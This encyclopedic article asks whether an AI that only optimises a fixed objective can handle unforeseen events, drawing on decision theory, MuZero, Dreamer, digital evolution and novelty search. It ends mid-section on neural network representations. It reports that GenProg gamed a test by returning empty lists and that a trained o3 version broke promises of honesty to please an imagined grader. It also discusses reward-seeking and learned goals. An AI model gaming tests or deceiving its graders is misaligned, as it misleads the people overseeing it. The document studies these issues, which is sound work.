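# Whether a System That Only Optimises a Fixed Objective Can Cope with the Unforeseen

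## What a pure optimiser is, and what "unforeseen" and "imagination" can mean

In decision theory and artificial intelligence, an optimiser is a system that picks whichever available option scores highest on some measure. A chess program that plays the move with the best predicted result is an optimiser, and so is a delivery firm's route planner. This measure, the system's *objective*, is a function that gives each outcome a number. Decision theorists call it a utility function, and machine learning researchers usually call it a reward function. Much of the theory of rational choice, and much of the worry about advanced AI, concerns an idealised system that does nothing except optimise.

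A common objection is that such a system would lack imagination and would therefore fail when something happened that nobody had planned for. The online essay *On the Impossibility of Intelligent Paperclip Maximizers* applies this objection to the stock example of a machine whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It argues that a machine unable to question that goal would also lack doubt, creativity and imagination. In the discussion below the essay, its author adds that an army of such machines would lose to an army of truly intelligent ones, because intelligence "gives advantages in unforeseen ways". The objection is hard to assess as it stands, because "unforeseen", "imagination" and even "has a goal" can each mean several things.

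### The parts of a pure optimiser

A *pure optimiser* computes every choice from a fixed objective and a *world model*, an internal representation of how its surroundings respond to actions. It uses the world model to predict the consequences of possible actions or plans, and a search procedure keeps the one with the best predicted score on the objective. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimiser in nearly these terms, as a system that searches internally for whatever scores high on an objective explicitly represented inside it. Only the objective has to stay fixed, so the world model can change with every observation.

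Actions rarely have certain results, so the optimiser needs a rule for ranking gambles. The standard rule is to maximise *expected utility*, the average score of an action's possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the formula for an act $A$ as

$$EU(A) = \sum_{o \in O} P_A(o)\,U(o)$$

where $O$ is the set of outcomes, $P_A(o)$ the probability of outcome $o$ if the agent does $A$, and $U(o)$ the score of that outcome.

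A warehouse robot carries goods from the shelves to a packing station, and its objective is minus the delivery time in seconds. The central aisle takes 60 seconds when it is clear and 200 when a pallet is in the way, which has a 5% chance of happening according to the robot's model. The outer aisle always takes 70 seconds. The expected utility of the central aisle is 0.95 × (−60) + 0.05 × (−200) = −67, against −70 for the outer aisle, so the robot takes the central one.

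The size of the scores matters as well as their order. If the designers had used minus the *square* of the delivery time, a faster delivery would still always score higher, but the central aisle would now score −5,420 and the outer aisle −4,900, so the robot would take the outer aisle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same point with a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella, where changing the numbers but keeping their order reverses the advice. Whoever writes an objective therefore also determines how much risk the system will take, even if they didn't mean to.

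### Three kinds of surprise

Suppose the robot turns into the central aisle and meets a pallet. This is a surprise only in the sense that it was unlikely. The model had given the pallet a probability of 5%, and the robot's choice of aisle was correct on the information it had. Once the robot's camera detects the pallet, that probability rises to one, the expected scores change and the robot takes another route. The ordinary rule for such learning is conditionalisation, which replaces the agent's old probabilities with probabilities conditional on what it has learned. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* states the rule for propositions to which the agent had already assigned positive probability, as the robot had to the pallet.

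Now suppose the search finds a route through a gap between two shelving units that saves 15 seconds. The engineers never thought of this shortcut, but the robot's model contains the gap and correctly predicts the journey time. The shortcut is therefore *unforeseen by the designer* but foreseen by the system. AI safety researchers care about such discoveries because, while they may be welcome, they may also send a heavy machine through a space where people stand.

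A flood from a burst pipe is different because the robot's model has variables for its position, its battery, the stock and the state of each aisle, but none for water. The world model does not represent the flood and so assigns it no probability, which makes the flood *unforeseen by the agent*. This is not the same as assigning it a probability of zero. If a model included "the aisle is on fire" with a probability of zero, fire would still appear in the calculation. In the standard theory, states, acts and outcomes all divide up one fixed set of possibilities, and the formula sums over that set, which does not include the flood.

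Economists call this condition unawareness. *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness* (Francetich and Schipper, 2025) studies a buyer who commissions something complex, such as a new weapon system, and cannot conceive of everything that affects the supplier's costs. She offers the contracts that are best for the range of costs she knows about. Suppliers with costs above that range would find no contract worth signing, so they have a reason to tell her that such costs exist. When she is unaware only of unusually low costs, no supplier has a reason to tell her, and she never finds out. More careful calculation would not help her in either case, because it would still leave out the costs she is unaware of.

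Whether an event counts as unlikely or unforeseen depends on how coarse the agent's model is. If the robot's model includes "aisle impassable, whatever the cause", it covers part of the flood, and the robot can route around the water. The model still doesn't cover damage to the robot's motors.

### Three abilities called imagination

Philosophers have no agreed definition of imagination. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imagination* (2011, revised January 2026), it is doubtful that any one component of the mind could play all the roles people give to imagination. Kendall Walton, who wrote perhaps the most influential modern book on the subject, declined to say what all imaginings have in common, and Bence Nanay argues that scientifically informed accounts of the mind should drop the term. Three abilities matter for the objection to optimisers, and "it has no imagination"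 means something different for each one.

**Simulation** is working out what would happen if one did something. In *Imagination*, an entry in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kind (2017) lists such "what if" reasoning among the things that philosophers have used imagination to explain. A pure optimiser can simulate by definition, though it may do so badly. To score the outer aisle, the robot must predict a journey that it may never make. Not every account of imagination requires pictures in the mind's eye. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Peter Langland-Hassan holds that believing something to be merely possible can be a way of imagining it.

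**Ingenuity** is finding means that are not obvious. It is close to what Gregory Currie and Ian Ravenscroft call creative imagination, which an earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry glosses as combining ideas in unexpected and unconventional ways. Whether an optimiser has it depends on how it searches. A robot that can only choose among an engineer's twelve routes will never find a gap between the shelves that those routes leave out, but a robot that plans individual wheel movements might, even if both have the same objective. A system's lack of ingenuity therefore need not come from its fixed objective, although a fixed objective might still steer a search away from the best solutions.

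**Invention** is forming concepts or goals that one did not have before. To deal with the flood as a flood, the robot needs a variable for water. The definition of a pure optimiser allows it to acquire one, since only the objective is fixed, not the model. But the expected-utility formula doesn't produce new variables, because something else has to supply the set of possibilities it starts from. The robot can also adopt new *instrumental* goals, such as recharging or clearing a drain, which it pursues because they help with another goal. By definition, it cannot adopt a new final goal. With respect to final goals, then, it is true that the robot has no imagination, and the remaining question is whether this is a disadvantage, and by whose standard.

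### Narrow objectives and narrow ability

An objective is narrow when only a few features of an outcome affect the score, whereas ability is narrow when a system can reach its goals only in a few kinds of surroundings. The two often occur together, as in a route planner, which is probably why people confuse them. The paperclip maximiser has a narrow objective but broad ability. The Alignment Forum, a site for technical writing on AI safety, describes it (under the name "squiggle maximizer") as an extremely powerful optimiser whose goal humans would consider almost worthless. Conversely, a warehouse robot could have an objective that counts the welfare of everyone in the building but be able only to drive and lift. Expected-utility theory allows both cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it a common misconception that a utility function must ignore ethical considerations.

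The essay on paperclip maximisers begins with a thought experiment that fits this distinction fairly well. Every algorithm that can run on finite hardware is put into a robot body in a simulated Earth, and the one that makes the most paperclips is selected. If creativity raises the number of paperclips, this selection favours creative algorithms. The losing army in the later discussion, by contrast, consists of "chess engines" in a complicated environment, and their weakness is their narrow ability. One commenter objected that most people use "artificial general intelligence" for any system that can solve many problems in many environments, including systems that cannot question their final goals.

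The author does link goal to ability, arguing that a ban on questioning the goal leaves a blind spot, with uncertain effects on the rest of the system's thinking. This may be true, but it is a claim about how minds work and needs its own support. *Intelligence Entails Ethics* (Morari, 2026) defends a stronger version, calling the paperclip maximiser a logical contradiction. Both writers reject the *orthogonality thesis*, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal.

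### Pursuing an objective and being trained on one

Developers usually make a modern AI system by training a neural network, adjusting its parameters so that its outputs score better on some measure, rather than by writing in an objective and leaving the system to plan. The finished network does not necessarily pursue that measure. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a bottle cap, which a designer has optimised to keep water in but which does not optimise anything itself. They also describe an agent trained to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. The agent may learn to seek doors or to seek red things, and nobody could tell which from its training score. In a maze with blue doors and red objects, the two goals would lead it to different places.

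Alex Turner took the point further in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). He argued that reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, and that these need not involve any thought of reward. He defines a "reward optimiser" as an agent that reliably prefers getting the reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting the reward, and he argued that training would not generally produce one. In a later essay on his site, Turner keeps the main claim but drops one argument for it. That argument assumed that a system early in reinforcement learning (training by reward) would know nothing about reward, but language models have already learned about it from text by that stage.

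In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) took intermediate versions of OpenAI's o3 language model from a training run without safety training. They fine-tuned copies of each version on invented documents about the grader, the automated process that scores outputs. One set of documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task, and the other described one that rewards honesty. A late version broke an explicit promise of honesty in 87% of trials after training on the first set and in 9% after training on the second. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. Beliefs about the grader clearly guided the late version's behaviour. However, the experiment does not meet Turner's stricter test, and it does not establish that approval was the model's final goal, because the researchers deliberately count a model as reward-seeking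 even if it seeks approval as a means to something else.

A robot trained on delivery times might search for ways to deliver quickly, or for ways to achieve something else that accompanied fast deliveries in training. It might also follow learned habits without searching. An argument about pure optimisers applies to the robot only if someone has shown that it is one.

### The disputed argument

With these distinctions in place, the objection can take a form definite enough to test:

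1. A pure optimiser computes every choice from a fixed objective and its world model.
2. A system that chooses in this way has no imagination.
3. In a complex world, events occur that nobody planned for.
4. Coping with such events takes imagination.
5. So a pure optimiser fails when such events occur.
6. A system with general capability and no fixed objective has the imagination to cope with them.
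7. So, in a complex world, such a system does better than a pure optimiser.

Premise 1 is a definition, and few people would deny premise 3. Premise 6 links general capability to the absence of a fixed objective, though the two need not go together. The step to 5 works only if "imagination" means the same thing in premises 2 and 4. If it means simulation, premise 2 is false. If it means adopting new final goals, premise 2 is true but premise 4 looks doubtful, since a robot does not obviously need a new final goal to get around a flood. The argument is strongest if imagination means finding clever ways to reach a given goal or inventing new concepts.

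## The view that optimisation already contains imagination

Defenders of the pure optimiser reject premise 2, the claim that a system which computes every choice from a fixed objective has no imagination. They argue that imagination is part of optimising well, because to find the best outcome a system has to consider things that have not happened and means that nobody has tried. It can then use its objective to judge which of them are worth anything. They conclude that a good enough optimiser with a fixed objective will have as much imagination as its task needs.

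### A creative idea has to be good at something

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, made this case in a November 2008 essay on creativity. He began with the popular idea that creative people break rules. Before the internal combustion engine, a sensible rule for carriage builders was never to light a fire on board. The engine broke that rule, but it was creative because the vehicle still went somewhere. Nobody would have admired the idea if the carriage had exploded. Surprise isn't enough either, since a one-in-a-million quantum event is surprising without being creative.

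Yudkowsky concluded that a creative idea ranks high in a person's preference ordering, which lists options from best to worst, but low in their search ordering, which lists options in the order the person would consider them. The warehouse robot's shortcut between the shelving units fits this definition because it ranks high on the objective, but an engineer listing routes would start with the aisles and might never think of it.

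On this view, creativity requires a goal, because without one nothing counts as a solution. Yudkowsky agreed that creative people change what they are trying to do, but he held that they change their instrumental goals rather than their final ones. Someone who needs food can walk instead of driving, go to a restaurant instead of a supermarket, or grow vegetables. Deciding to prefer starvation would be a more fundamental change, but it would take no ingenuity. If he is right, the freedom to question a final goal, which the essay on paperclip maximisers treats as essential to intelligence, adds nothing to creativity.

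Moral change is the hard case for this view. Yudkowsky accepted that people and societies revise their deepest values and sometimes call this progress, but he argued that such a change can only be progress by some standard. This is plausible, but the person need not have had that standard from the beginning or been able to write it down. A pure optimiser needs its objective in advance. Someone who discovers what matters to them only by living differently for a while may be following a standard that no earlier statement of their goals contained.

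### Measuring a search in bits

Two months before that essay, in *Optimization* (2008), Yudkowsky had proposed a measure of how much an optimiser achieves, and he developed it in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). One counts the possible outcomes that the system ranks at least as high as the one it reached, and divides by the number of all possible outcomes. The result is the chance that a random pick would have done as well. Because these chances are usually tiny, the measure takes the base-2 logarithm of the reciprocal:

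$$\text{optimisation power} = \log_2 \frac{\text{number of possible outcomes}}{\text{number at least as good as the one achieved}}$$

Hitting a one-in-a-million target takes about 20 bits of optimisation, since $2^{20}$ is 1,048,576. If the robot's route has ten moves, each in one of four directions, there are $4^{10}$ routes, which is also 1,048,576. Finding the single best route therefore takes the planner exactly 20 bits. If four routes tie for best, finding any one of them takes 18 bits.

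The measure depends only on how small a target the system hit, not on how the system got there. Yudkowsky illustrated the difference with Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. An ordinary player can predict Deep Blue's victory far more easily than its moves. Its goal never changes, yet the way it reaches that goal still surprises people, so a fixed goal does not imply predictable behaviour.

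The number of bits is a poor measure of imagination, however. One commenter pointed out that if nobody counts the attempts, the best algorithm is usually an exhaustive search. A program that tried all 1,048,576 routes would score the full 20 bits by exhaustive search alone. Yudkowsky's answer was to divide optimisation power by the resources used, and he defined intelligence as *efficient* optimisation. Ingenuity then means reaching a small target in few attempts. He also observed that people give little credit for solutions that come to them easily, even when a chimpanzee would find the same solutions very hard. Whether an idea looks creative therefore depends on the order in which the observer would search for solutions.

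### How a planner with a learned model imagines

*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes MuZero, a DeepMind program that reaches its targets with comparatively few attempts. MuZero starts without the rules of the games it plays and learns three functions instead. A representation function turns recent observations, such as the last positions on a Go board, into a *hidden state*, a set of numbers summarising the situation. A dynamics function takes a hidden state and a hypothetical action and predicts the immediate reward and the next hidden state. A prediction function estimates, for any hidden state, which actions are worth trying and how much reward will follow.

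Before each move, MuZero runs through the following loop:

1. It proposes an action, favouring actions that looked promising at the outset or have done well in the search so far.
2. It rolls the model forward to the state that should result, and goes on proposing actions until it reaches a state it has not yet examined.
3. It scores the new state with the prediction function.
4. It revises its estimate of every action along the path by averaging in the new score, and starts again.

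MuZero's search makes 800 passes through possible futures for each move in a board game and 50 in an Atari video game. It then chooses a move according to how often the search tried each one. Nearly all the futures it examines never occur, and this *simulation* exists only because it raises the score.

At Go, chess and shogi, MuZero matched the superhuman play of AlphaZero, an earlier program that had the rules built in. It also beat the previous best system in 42 of 57 Atari games. In Go it kept improving when given up to ten seconds per move, about a hundred times what it had in training. In Atari the benefit of more planning levelled off at around 100 passes. Schrittwieser and colleagues tentatively put this down to a less accurate model, which would limit how much imagining more outcomes could help.

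MuZero also has a limited form of *invention*. Its hidden states do not have to match anything in the real game, and training shapes them only to predict rewards, values and good moves. Its designers did not specify variables for territory or enemies, so it formed whatever variables it uses while optimising a fixed objective. But nothing in this kind of training leads a system to represent things that have never affected its score, so a robot trained the same way in a dry warehouse would probably have no variable for water.

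Dreamer, another line of agents, does its imagining during training. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) presents the fourth version and tests it on finding diamonds in the video game Minecraft, which takes experienced players about 20 minutes, or some 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions. Dreamer 4 learned from 2,541 hours of recorded human play. It first learned to predict the next frames of video from the earlier frames and the player's actions, then to predict rewards and copy the players. In the last phase, it practised entirely inside its own world model, which generated the consequences of each action. A learned reward function scored these consequences, and training made actions more likely if they had turned out better than expected.

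The finished agent then played 1,000 hour-long games in the real Minecraft. It made a stone pickaxe in over 90% of them, made an iron pickaxe in 29%, and found diamonds in 0.7%. Agents trained with imagined practice did better than those trained by imitation alone, and the difference was larger for harder items.

Dreamer 4 is weaker evidence of ingenuity than MuZero because a penalty in training kept the agent close to the behaviour it had copied from people, and a fixed sequence of prompts during the test led it through the intermediate tasks on the way to diamonds. MuZero had no human games to copy, so it had to find its strategies in its own play. Dreamer 4 also fits the definition of a pure optimiser less well, because it did its imagined practice before the game began and during play acts on what it learned in training, without searching ahead.

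### Ingenuity without foresight

Some optimisers find unexpected solutions without a world model. In digital evolution, a computer copies a population of programs or designs with random changes, keeps those that score best on a *fitness function*, and repeats this for many generations. In *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2020) collected first-hand accounts of results that astonished the people running such experiments. They counted a result as creative if it was both original and effective, a definition close to Yudkowsky's.

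Laura Grabowski and colleagues evolved digital organisms to follow a trail of nutrients. The organisms scored points for covering more of the trail and lost points for stepping off it. They could sense food beneath them and when to turn, but not where the trail ended, so the researchers expected the best organism to take one step too many and incur a small penalty. One run produced an organism with a perfect score, which had evolved a step counter and stopped exactly at the end of the trail.

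A second case is closer to the unforeseen event in the disputed argument. In 1996, David Moriarty and Risto Miikkulainen were evolving neural networks to make a simulated robot arm reach for a point in the air. After a change to the simulator, evolution took five times as long, because a bug had disabled the arm's main motor and the arm could no longer turn directly towards distant targets. The evolved controllers instead swung the elbow slowly away from the target and then whipped it back, so that inertia turned the whole robot. Nobody had planned for the dead motor, and evolution found a way around it using only the fixed objective. However, evolution could test one controller after another on the broken arm, while a real robot whose motor fails in the middle of a delivery has to cope without those trials.

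Adrian Thompson evolved the wiring of a reconfigurable chip to tell a high-frequency signal from a lower one, and after 5,000 generations he had a perfect circuit. When he disabled parts not connected to the main circuit, its performance fell. The circuit was apparently exploiting subtle electromagnetic effects between components, which a human engineer would not have considered. The design was ingenious, but it depended on quirks of that particular chip and on the temperature of the laboratory, so it was useless in other conditions.

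The same ingenuity can be unwelcome. GenProg, a system that evolves repairs for faulty software, once had to fix a sorting program. It made the program return an empty list every time, which passed the test because the test only checked that no numbers were out of order.

These cases refute the idea that a process with a fixed objective can only produce what its designers had in mind. They can't show how often this happens, because Lehman and colleagues picked the most striking stories from 90 submissions. Some of the best-known cases also came from searches that reward variety as well as performance. For example, a six-legged robot learned to walk on its elbows through MAP-Elites, an algorithm that looks for the best solution in each of many categories of behaviour.

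### Is reward enough?

*Reward is enough* (2021), by David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton, proposes the general hypothesis that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward. One of its examples is a squirrel whose reward is to avoid hunger. The squirrel has to recognise good nuts, remember where it buried them, plan for the winter and mislead other squirrels about its stores. None of these abilities needs its own objective, because a rich environment makes them all useful for a single simple goal. On this hypothesis, imagination would be another ability that an agent develops because it helps maximise reward.

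The hypothesis is hard to test because it doesn't say how much experience an agent would need. Silver and his colleagues didn't guarantee that learning would be efficient, and natural evolution took billions of years. The hypothesis also leaves open what an agent produced by reward would go on to pursue. If Alex Turner is right about training, reward could be enough to create imagination without creating the pure optimiser that the disputed argument describes.

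Peter Vamplew and colleagues replied in *Scalar reward is not enough* (2022) that much of intelligence involves several objectives, which a scalar reward, a single number, represents badly. They preferred a vector, which keeps a separate score for each objective. The usual way of merging scores into one number is a weighted sum, which can rule out a balanced option. Suppose the warehouse robot has three routes that score (10, 0), (4, 4) and (0, 10) for speed and safety. With any weights that add up to one, at least one of the extreme routes scores 5 or more, while the balanced route scores 4. The robot will never take the balanced route, even if everybody in the building would prefer it.

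Making the objective the lower of the two scores would solve this particular problem, because the balanced route would win with 4 against 0. Vamplew and colleagues argue more convincingly that an agent that has learned about speed and safety separately can adjust quickly when their relative importance changes, whereas an agent that has learned only their sum lacks the information to do so. They also warned that maximising one number could produce unsafe behaviour when the number omits something important. But this dispute is about the form of the objective. An agent with a vector of objectives is still optimising, and nothing in their reply suggests that it has more or less imagination than an agent with a single objective.

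Silver and Sutton themselves moved some way from a fixed reward in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They expect future agents to learn mainly from interacting with the world, and less from human text, because data from people can't take an agent far beyond what people already know. The rewards would come from measurable consequences. An agent helping someone to get fitter might receive a reward based on heart rate, sleep and steps, and the user's feedback would adjust that mixture over time. Silver and Sutton add that such a system could change course before a badly chosen reward, such as one for making paperclips, did serious damage. The proposal gives only partial support to the claim that a fixed objective suffices, because the reward that guides the agent's everyday learning would change, even if one can describe the user's satisfaction as a fixed higher-level objective.

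### Where the search ordering comes from

A commenter on Yudkowsky's creativity essay thought it had left out the difficult part. The commenter argued that someone who is constantly surprised by excellent ideas has a bad search ordering, while someone with a perfect ordering would never need creativity, because the best idea would come first. The commenter concluded that creativity is having a good search ordering. This is a serious objection, because an objective doesn't contain a search ordering. The robot's objective determines how good the shortcut is once the search reaches it, but not when the search should try it.

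Another commenter wondered whether a correct ordering would amount to already knowing everything, and mentioned the "no free lunch" theorems. Roughly, under these theorems no search method is better than any other on average across all possible problems. A method can do well only if its ordering suits the problems it is used on. With unlimited computing power the ordering wouldn't matter. AIXI, a mathematical ideal of a reward maximiser, considers every computable environment, but no real machine could run it.

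In MuZero one can see exactly where the ordering enters. At each step of the search it picks the action $a$ with the highest value of

$$Q(s,a) + c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)}$$

Here $s$ is the state, $Q$ is the action's average score in the search so far, and $N$ counts how often the search has tried each action. $P$ is the *prior*, the probability that the prediction function assigns to an action before any search, and $c$ is a factor that starts at 1.25 and grows slowly. $Q$ reflects the preference ordering, and $P$ is the search ordering.

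The prior can keep the search from ever trying a good move. Suppose the favourite of two possible moves has a prior of 98% and an average score of 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the other has a prior of 2% and starts with a score of zero. By the formula, the search first tries the second move after about 640 passes. If that move's prior were 1%, the search would need more than 2,000 passes to reach it. MuZero makes only 800, so it would not consider the move, however good it was. During training on board games, MuZero uses random noise to give neglected moves a better chance of being tried.

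The optimiser's defenders can give a good account of where the prior $P$ comes from, at least in this case. Training adjusts the prior to match the results of the search. If the search keeps returning to a move that the prior had rated too low, the prior for that move goes up, and later searches start from a better ordering. By the end of training, the prior had absorbed most of what the search could find, and MuZero played Atari well with a single pass, which in effect means relying on the prior. This ordering developed entirely under a fixed objective, and nobody supplied it by hand.

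But learning it took a great deal of practice at the same games, about 20 billion frames for Atari. The other systems also drew their orderings from the past. Dreamer 4 took much of its ordering from human players, and digital evolution tries small variations on whatever has already worked. A one-off flood gives the robot nothing comparable to practise on, and an ordering learned on dry floors may put the right response near the bottom. The robot can still cope if its experience with other blocked aisles carries over. Success at Go doesn't settle the empirical question of whether learned orderings carry over to unfamiliar situations.

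In another exchange, in the comments on *Optimization*, a reader argued that optimising over a fixed set of concepts is fundamentally different from a process that changes the concepts along the way. Yudkowsky replied that new concepts mostly open up new paths to old goals. People who drill for geothermal energy to light their homes want what candle-makers wanted, though they rely on physics that candle-makers had never heard of. He conceded that an agent might have to restate its final goals in its new concepts. The reply shows that a goal can stay fixed while concepts change, but it does not explain what produces the new concepts or how a search could rank ideas that it cannot yet represent.

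Learning an ordering from the objective's own scores is also risky, because the scores have to point in the right direction before the search has reached a good solution. A deceptive objective's score falls or stays flat along the path to its best outcome, so the same training that improved MuZero's prior would teach a system to avoid the steps that lead there.

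## The view that fixed objectives mislead search

An objective can rank outcomes correctly and still be a poor guide to reaching the best one. In *Abandoning Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley (2011) argue that objectives tend to have this fault, and that it gets worse as goals become more ambitious, because an objective may not reward the *stepping stones*, the intermediate results a search must pass through to reach the goal. If they are right, a system that judges every step by its objective will lack ingenuity, especially when its goal is hard to reach.

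### Why a sound objective can mislead

Lehman and Stanley give the example of the Chinese finger trap, a woven tube that tightens around a person's fingers when they pull. Suppose the objective is to maximise the distance between the fingers. Pulling raises the score a little and then no further. To escape, the person must first push their fingers together, which loosens the tube but lowers the score.

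A pure optimiser that plans ahead can avoid this mistake. If its world model includes how the tube loosens, it can simulate pushing the fingers together and then sliding them out, and it will choose this plan because only the final outcome counts. The problem returns when a solution takes too many steps for the search to examine whole plans. With four options at each step, there are more than a billion billion sequences of thirty steps. The search must then choose which unfinished attempts to continue, and if it chooses by their score on the objective, it will discard the attempts that begin with pushing.

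Researchers in evolutionary computation already had several remedies for misleading objectives. Some protect unusual candidates from competition, and others accept occasional steps that lower the score. Lehman and Stanley object that these methods still rely on the objective for direction, so they fail if it misleads the search almost everywhere. Another remedy is to set a series of easier tasks that gradually become harder. This can work, but whoever designs the series has to know the intermediate steps in advance, which may be impossible for an ambitious goal.

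Lehman and Stanley call a problem deceptive if a reasonable evolutionary algorithm won't solve it in a reasonable amount of time. By this definition, whether an objective is deceptive depends partly on the search method.

Lehman and Stanley's model for an alternative is natural evolution, which has produced a great variety of complex organisms without any final objective. They draw on biologists, among them Stephen Jay Gould and Michael Lynch, who doubt that selection is the main cause of growing complexity. They describe this view as controversial and add that there is no evidence that evolution explicitly searches for novelty. Organisms still have to survive and reproduce, but there are many ways to do that, and evolution doesn't favour those that lead towards any particular future organism.

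### How novelty search works

*Novelty search*, the method that Lehman and Stanley propose, ignores the goal and rewards candidates for doing something new. When the candidates are neural networks that control robots, it works as follows:

1. It starts with a population of small, simple networks.
2. It runs a robot with each network and records the robot's behaviour as a few numbers, such as the place where the robot stopped.
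3. It compares this behaviour with those of the current population and with an archive of earlier behaviours that were new in their time.
4. It adds the behaviour to the archive if it is different enough from the others.
5. It makes altered copies of the networks whose behaviour was most unusual, and repeats the process with these copies.

The measure of how unusual a behaviour $x$ is, its *sparseness*, is its average distance from the $k$ most similar behaviours seen so far:

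$$\rho(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \text{dist}(x, \mu_i)$$

Here $\mu_i$ is the $i$-th nearest neighbour of $x$, and the experimenters choose both $k$ and how to measure distance. For example, if $k = 2$ and a warehouse robot's behaviour is the point on the floor where it stops, a robot that stops 1 metre and 3 metres from its two nearest neighbours has a sparseness of 2. One that stops 10 and 14 metres away has a sparseness of 12, so novelty search will breed from it, even if it is further from the packing station. Once several robots have stopped in that area, another robot that stops there will have a low sparseness.

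The goal has no influence on which networks reproduce. The experimenters check each robot against it only to know when to stop.

Lehman and Stanley give two reasons why novelty search doesn't have to try everything, which would take far too long. Many different networks produce the same behaviour, and the physical world limits what a robot can do, so there are far fewer behaviours than networks. The search also finds simple behaviours before complex ones, because its networks start small and grow. For example, a two-legged robot can fall over in a limited number of ways. After it has tried these, the only way to do something new is to stay upright for longer, and eventually this means walking.

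### Mazes and walking robots

In Lehman and Stanley's first experiment, a simulated robot had a fixed time to get through a maze. One version of the search selected robots by how close to the goal they finished, which rewarded robots for ending up in dead ends near the goal. Another version, novelty search, selected robots by how far they finished from where other robots had finished. Both versions used the same settings of NEAT, an algorithm that evolves neural networks by adjusting their connections and gradually adding new ones. A control version selected robots at random.

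Each version had 40 runs of up to 250,000 trials on each of two maps. On the easier map, novelty search and objective-based search both succeeded in every run, but novelty search needed 18,274 trials on average, compared with 56,334 for objective-based search. Random selection succeeded in 21 runs. On the harder map, a search has to pass through robots that finish much further from the goal before it finds one that reaches it. Objective-based search, which favours robots that finish closer to the goal, succeeded there in 3 runs, about as often as random selection, which succeeded in 4. Novelty search succeeded in 39.

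The second experiment gave a two-legged robot 15 simulated seconds to walk as far as it could. Its controller could sense only whether each foot was touching the ground. Almost all early controllers fall over at once. Walking needs a rhythm, but a controller that has just begun to swing its legs may fall sooner than one that topples forwards, and an objective that rewards distance then discards the rhythm. Novelty search compared the robots' positions second by second. Over 50 runs, the robots it evolved walked 4.04 metres on average, against 2.88 metres for objective-based search. Its best walker covered 13.7 metres, about twice as far as the best from objective-based search. The advantage was smaller than in the maze, and novelty search's results varied a good deal from run to run.

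In both experiments, people decided what counted as a different behaviour. For the maze they chose the robot's finishing position, and the goal is also defined by position. Lehman and Stanley tested how much this choice mattered. When they recorded only a robot's distance from the goal, so that robots in different parts of the maze could count as the same, novelty search solved the harder map in just 11 of 40 runs. Recording 200 points along each robot's path made no significant difference. Using a grid that distinguished only 16 finishing areas made the search about three times slower, but the search still worked.

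The method therefore tolerates irrelevant or imprecise detail, but it works poorly when the description of behaviour fails to capture the stepping stones. This limits its usefulness in unforeseen situations. A warehouse robot that measured novelty by finishing position would not count blocking a leak with a sack of sand as new, because it would finish where it had often finished before.

### Images that nobody was looking for

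Picbreeder was a website, launched in 2008, where visitors bred images much as people breed dogs. A visitor saw 15 images, picked one or more as parents, and received a new set of variations. A small neural network generated each image by computing each pixel's brightness from its position. NEAT altered the networks from one generation to the next. Visitors could publish their images, and others could breed from them.

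The site as a whole had no goal, but its visitors found butterflies, cars, faces and a well-known skull. The skull took 74 generations to evolve. Its ancestors included images that looked like a crescent, a doughnut and a dish, which someone who wanted a skull would have had no reason to select.

In *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, Woolley and Stanley (2011) used six Picbreeder images as objectives. They kept the same software and kind of network but replaced the human visitor with a function that scored each candidate by its resemblance to the target image. They ran the search 20 times for each target, for up to 30,000 generations per run, with 150 candidates per generation instead of 15.

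| Target | Successful runs (of 20) | Average generations, successful runs | Generations on Picbreeder | Average connections, re-evolved network | Connections, original network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple pattern | 14 | 3,774 | 1 | 23.4 | 5 |
| Crescent | 11 | 3,500 | 12 | 26.4 | 7 |
| Eye | 1 | 4,840 | 12 | 24 | 16 |
| Warp | 0 | – | 5 | – | 12 |
| Butterfly | 0 | – | 90 | – | 75 |
| Skull | 0 | – | 74 | – | 57 |

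The algorithm failed completely on three of the targets. When it succeeded, it produced larger networks than the originals. Woolley and Stanley attribute the extra size to the objective, which rewards small local improvements. The search adds one piece of network to fix one part of the picture, then another to fix the next, and never finds the simple structure that would produce the whole picture.

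The same algorithm and type of network had produced these images before, so neither seems to explain the failure. Woolley and Stanley argue that a scoring function that measured resemblance more accurately would have made the results worse. The ancestors of the eye look nothing like an eye for about the first seven generations, so a stricter measure would eliminate them sooner.

Their reply convincingly explains why the search failed, but the comparison with Picbreeder is less fair than it looks, because no Picbreeder visitor had to produce that skull. Nobody would have called the site a failure if the skull had never appeared, whereas a search with a target fails unless it reaches that target. Woolley and Stanley acknowledge that NEAT found the skull only once, and that even a person would find it virtually impossible to breed it again from scratch. They argue that the achievement to explain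 is the steady supply of interesting images rather than any single image.

This is a good argument for open-ended search when any interesting result will do. It doesn't help much with the warehouse robot in a flood, because the robot needs one particular result, a way round the water.

### Two networks that draw the same skull

Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) returned to the skull in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* to ask whether two networks with the same output can differ internally, depending on how they came to produce it.

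They converted the evolved skull network into a conventional layered network that performs exactly the same computation. They then gave this layout random weights (the strengths of the connections) and trained it to draw the same skull using stochastic gradient descent. This standard method for training neural networks repeatedly makes small changes to all the weights to reduce the error. After 100,000 steps, the trained network's image was effectively identical to the original.

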